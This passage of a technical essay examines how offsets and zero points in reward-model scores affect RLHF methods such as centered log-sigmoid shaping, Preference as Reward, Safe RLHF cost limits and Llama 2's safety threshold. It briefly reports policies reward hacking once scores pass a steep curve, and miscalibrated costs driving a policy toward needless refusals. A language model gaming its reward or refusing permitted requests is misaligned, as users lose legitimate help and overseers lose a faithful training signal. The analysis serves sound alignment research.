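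Offsets can do more damage when the team adds transformed scores for two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the paper's example, response 1 beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both qualities, while response 2 does so 45 percent of the time on the first and 99 percent on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed scores favor response 1 by a factor of 1.8. Adding 3 to every score for the first quality without moving its reference makes both responses look good on that quality, and the transformed total then slightly favors response 2. The same offset wouldn't affect a comparison of raw sums, because both would rise by 3.

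In an experiment on helpfulness, the team tested the two parts of their method separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid did not change the results, as expected, since the subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores made the results worse than ordinary training, while combining the two steps improved them. This is good evidence that the log-sigmoid needs a suitable zero point, but it doesn't show whether one constant for all prompts would be enough. The reference varied by prompt and was also set at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so subtracting it changed both the prompt offsets and the overall level.

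Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method, *Preference as Reward* (PAR), subtracts the score of a sample from the starting model from the response's score, applies the sigmoid to the difference, and averages the result over ten such samples. Sigmoid-like functions consistently gave higher win rates when applied to these differences than to raw scores. The differences are near zero when training begins, where the sigmoid is steepest.

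Another of the paper's curves is nearly a direct test of a global offset. It subtracts 3 from every lead before applying a sigmoid three times as steep. At a lead of zero, the curve's slope is about 2,000 times smaller than it would be without the subtraction. The policy improved slowly at first, and reward hacking followed once its scores had passed the steep part of the curve. The result supports the algebra, although the paper describes it as a test of the curve's shape, not of the zero point.

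Linear rescaling, like centering each prompt, avoids the problem. A straight line has no flat part, so prompt offsets still cancel. Fu and colleagues rescaled rewards this way, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with another language model as judge, the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 67.0 percent against the starting model, compared with 70.8 percent for PAR, 47.6 percent for the centered log-sigmoid and 0.1 percent for unshaped rewards. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0 percent, even though it removes the global offset. The clipping limits rise along with the policy's scores, which may be why they didn't prevent reward hacking.

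Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work out which reward between 0 and a limit B leads to the policy with the highest average score. This reward gives B to responses that score above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The best threshold for a prompt equals the resulting policy's average score on that prompt.

In their example, a starting model gives 90 percent of its probability to an answer that scores 1 and 10 percent to an answer that scores 2. With β = 1, training on the raw scores raises the better answer's probability to 23 percent. Using a reward of 3 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest raises it to 69 percent, and the best threshold is 1.69. If an offset added 2 to both scores and the threshold stayed at 1.69, both answers would get a reward of 3 and training wouldn't change the model's probabilities. Wang,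 Lin and colleagues avoid this by computing the threshold from sampled responses to the same prompt, so it would rise to 3.69.

In practice they replace the sudden jump with a sigmoid and use the rewards to guide a frozen model as it writes. On Reddit questions, one of their two decoding methods gave average scores of 3.10 with unshaped rewards, 2.96 with a fixed cap, 3.18 with the sigmoid centered on each prompt's mean, and 3.37 with the computed threshold. With the other method, the cap scored slightly higher than no shaping (3.29 compared with 3.26), and the computed threshold again scored highest, at 3.40. The cap also has a different shape from the sigmoid, so we can't attribute its weaker results to the zero point alone.

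### Zero as a safety limit

A threshold can also be part of the training goal. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. It then trains the policy to maximize the average helpfulness score while keeping the average cost, plus an adjustable margin, at or below zero. A multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, rising while the policy is over the limit and falling once it is under.

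An offset in the helpfulness scores doesn't affect this goal, but an offset in the costs moves the safety limit. If every cost is 2 too low, a policy with a true average cost of 1 appears to average −1. The multiplier then falls, so training puts less weight on harm even though the policy is over the limit. If every cost is 2 too high, training keeps pushing a safe policy to become safer, probably by refusing more requests.

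Dai and colleagues set their cost model's zero point deliberately. Their labelers compare responses and also mark each one as safe or harmful. The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the safety labels, and the labels place zero where a response is equally likely to be safe or harmful. The scores for the starting model's responses were split almost evenly around zero, and people marked 53 percent of those responses as harmful, so the zero point seems about right on average.

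A global correction is enough for a limit on the average cost, because prompt offsets affect that average only through their mean. The researchers first set a stricter goal, that every response have a cost of at most zero, which would require the correct zero on every prompt. They relaxed it because it was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A limit on the average can also allow serious failures, since nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later work that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Prompt offsets can affect such a limit even if they average zero.

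After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that people marked as harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, and the adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of them. Unlike a fixed weight, an adjustable multiplier needs a meaningful zero, so the comparison suggests that the labels were worth collecting. The team did not test the effect of shifting the costs.

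### Filtering and mixing scores

Developers also use thresholds to sort responses from many prompts. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) counts a response as harmful if it scores below −3 and helpful if it scores above −2. The researchers chose these cutoffs after looking at the scores, so the cutoffs account for any global offset in that reward model, but they would have to choose new ones for a different reward model.

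Looking at the overall range of scores doesn't correct prompt offsets. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and two prompts have average scores of 2 and −2 only because of their offsets. A cutoff of 1 keeps 84 percent of responses to the first prompt and 0.1 percent of responses to the second. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *RLBFF* that a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The clearest experimental evidence is Xu and colleagues' self-labeling test, in which using one threshold for all prompts lowered accuracy without a centering penalty and raised it with one.

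Keeping the best quarter of responses to each prompt would avoid the problem, but it would also keep bad responses to prompts where every response is bad. Some reward models may not need this per-prompt selection. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta compared its reward models' scores with ratings on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall, even though the models were trained on comparisons. Their prompt offsets may have been small or may have reflected real differences in quality.

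Meta also used a threshold to choose between two reward models during PPO. A response received its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if σ of the safety score was below 0.15 (a raw score below −1.73). Otherwise, it received its helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below this cutoff were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all unsafe responses fell below it. Adding 1 to every safety score would put more unsafe responses above the cutoff unless Meta also raised it.

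The switch creates a second problem, because it compares one model's scores with another's. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt have safety scores of −1.8 and −1.7, and both have a helpfulness score of 1. The first response gets a reward of −1.8 and the second gets 1, so the safer response gets the higher reward. If the helpfulness model has an offset of −5, the second response gets −4, and the policy is rewarded more for the slightly less safe response. Meta then standardized the combined rewards, but this transforms both values in the same way, so it can't restore the order. Centering each model's scores globally would help on average, but a prompt offset in either model could still reverse the order on particular prompts.

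When Meta trained its safety reward model with an added loss based on safety labels for single responses, the share of unsafe responses caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent. The gain may come partly from better ranking and partly from a better-placed zero.

### Rewards at every step

Some reward models score every time step, like Christiano and colleagues' model for games and robots. Adding a constant c to every score has no effect when comparing clips of equal length, because it cancels. But it adds cT to the total reward for an episode of T steps, which changes the agent's goal if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts.

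Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Its total is −10 if it takes 10 steps and −30 if it takes 30. Adding 2 points to every step changes those totals to 10 and 30, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

The evidence of harm is strongest when episodes vary in length. Knox and colleagues report that the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons performed "catastrophically poorly" in grid worlds with such episodes unless they added a workaround. This happened with both simulated and human preferences. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

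Centering can't solve this problem and can even cause it. In the example, the average reward per step is −1. Subtracting it gives every step a reward of zero, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal. Engineers need a zero point that separates steps worth taking from steps that aren't, and they could get one from comparisons between clips of different lengths. Knox and colleagues instead model people's choices by how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior. Under this model, a constant that changes the best behavior also changes the predicted choices, so the data can rule it out.

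Most language-model reward models give one score at the end of a response, so a constant offset in the scores doesn't favor longer answers. It can favor them if engineers average token scores when they train the reward model but add them up during reinforcement learning. An offset of 0.05 per token would then add 10 points to a 200-token answer and 20 points to a 400-token answer. If engineers add up token scores in both stages, comparisons between answers of different lengths constrain the offset. Subtracting a single constant can correct the offset if the offset is the same for all prompts. If the offset varies by prompt, training will favor long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

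Discounting can make the value of an offset depend on answer length, even when the model receives only one score at the end. Fu and colleagues multiplied future rewards by 0.999 for each token of delay. An offset of 5 is then worth 5 points if the policy ends its answer now, but only 3.2 if it writes 450 more tokens first, which favors shorter answers. PPO's λ setting creates a bias in the same direction, but the bias from discounting remains after the value function has learned the offset.

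Rescaling token rewards can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues tested an option that subtracts the mean μ of all token rewards in a small batch, divides by their standard deviation s, and then adds μ back. A token reward of zero becomes μ − μ/s. If every response has 30 tokens and a final score of 4, and we ignore the KL penalty, each token before the last gets about −0.05, for a total of −1.5. If the final scores were −4, each would get 0.05 instead. The option made the team's summaries shorter, as expected from the formula when scores are positive, but they didn't test that explanation. Not adding μ back would increase the length penalty to about −0.19 per token. Engineers can avoid this penalty by centering the score of the whole response before they assign rewards to tokens.
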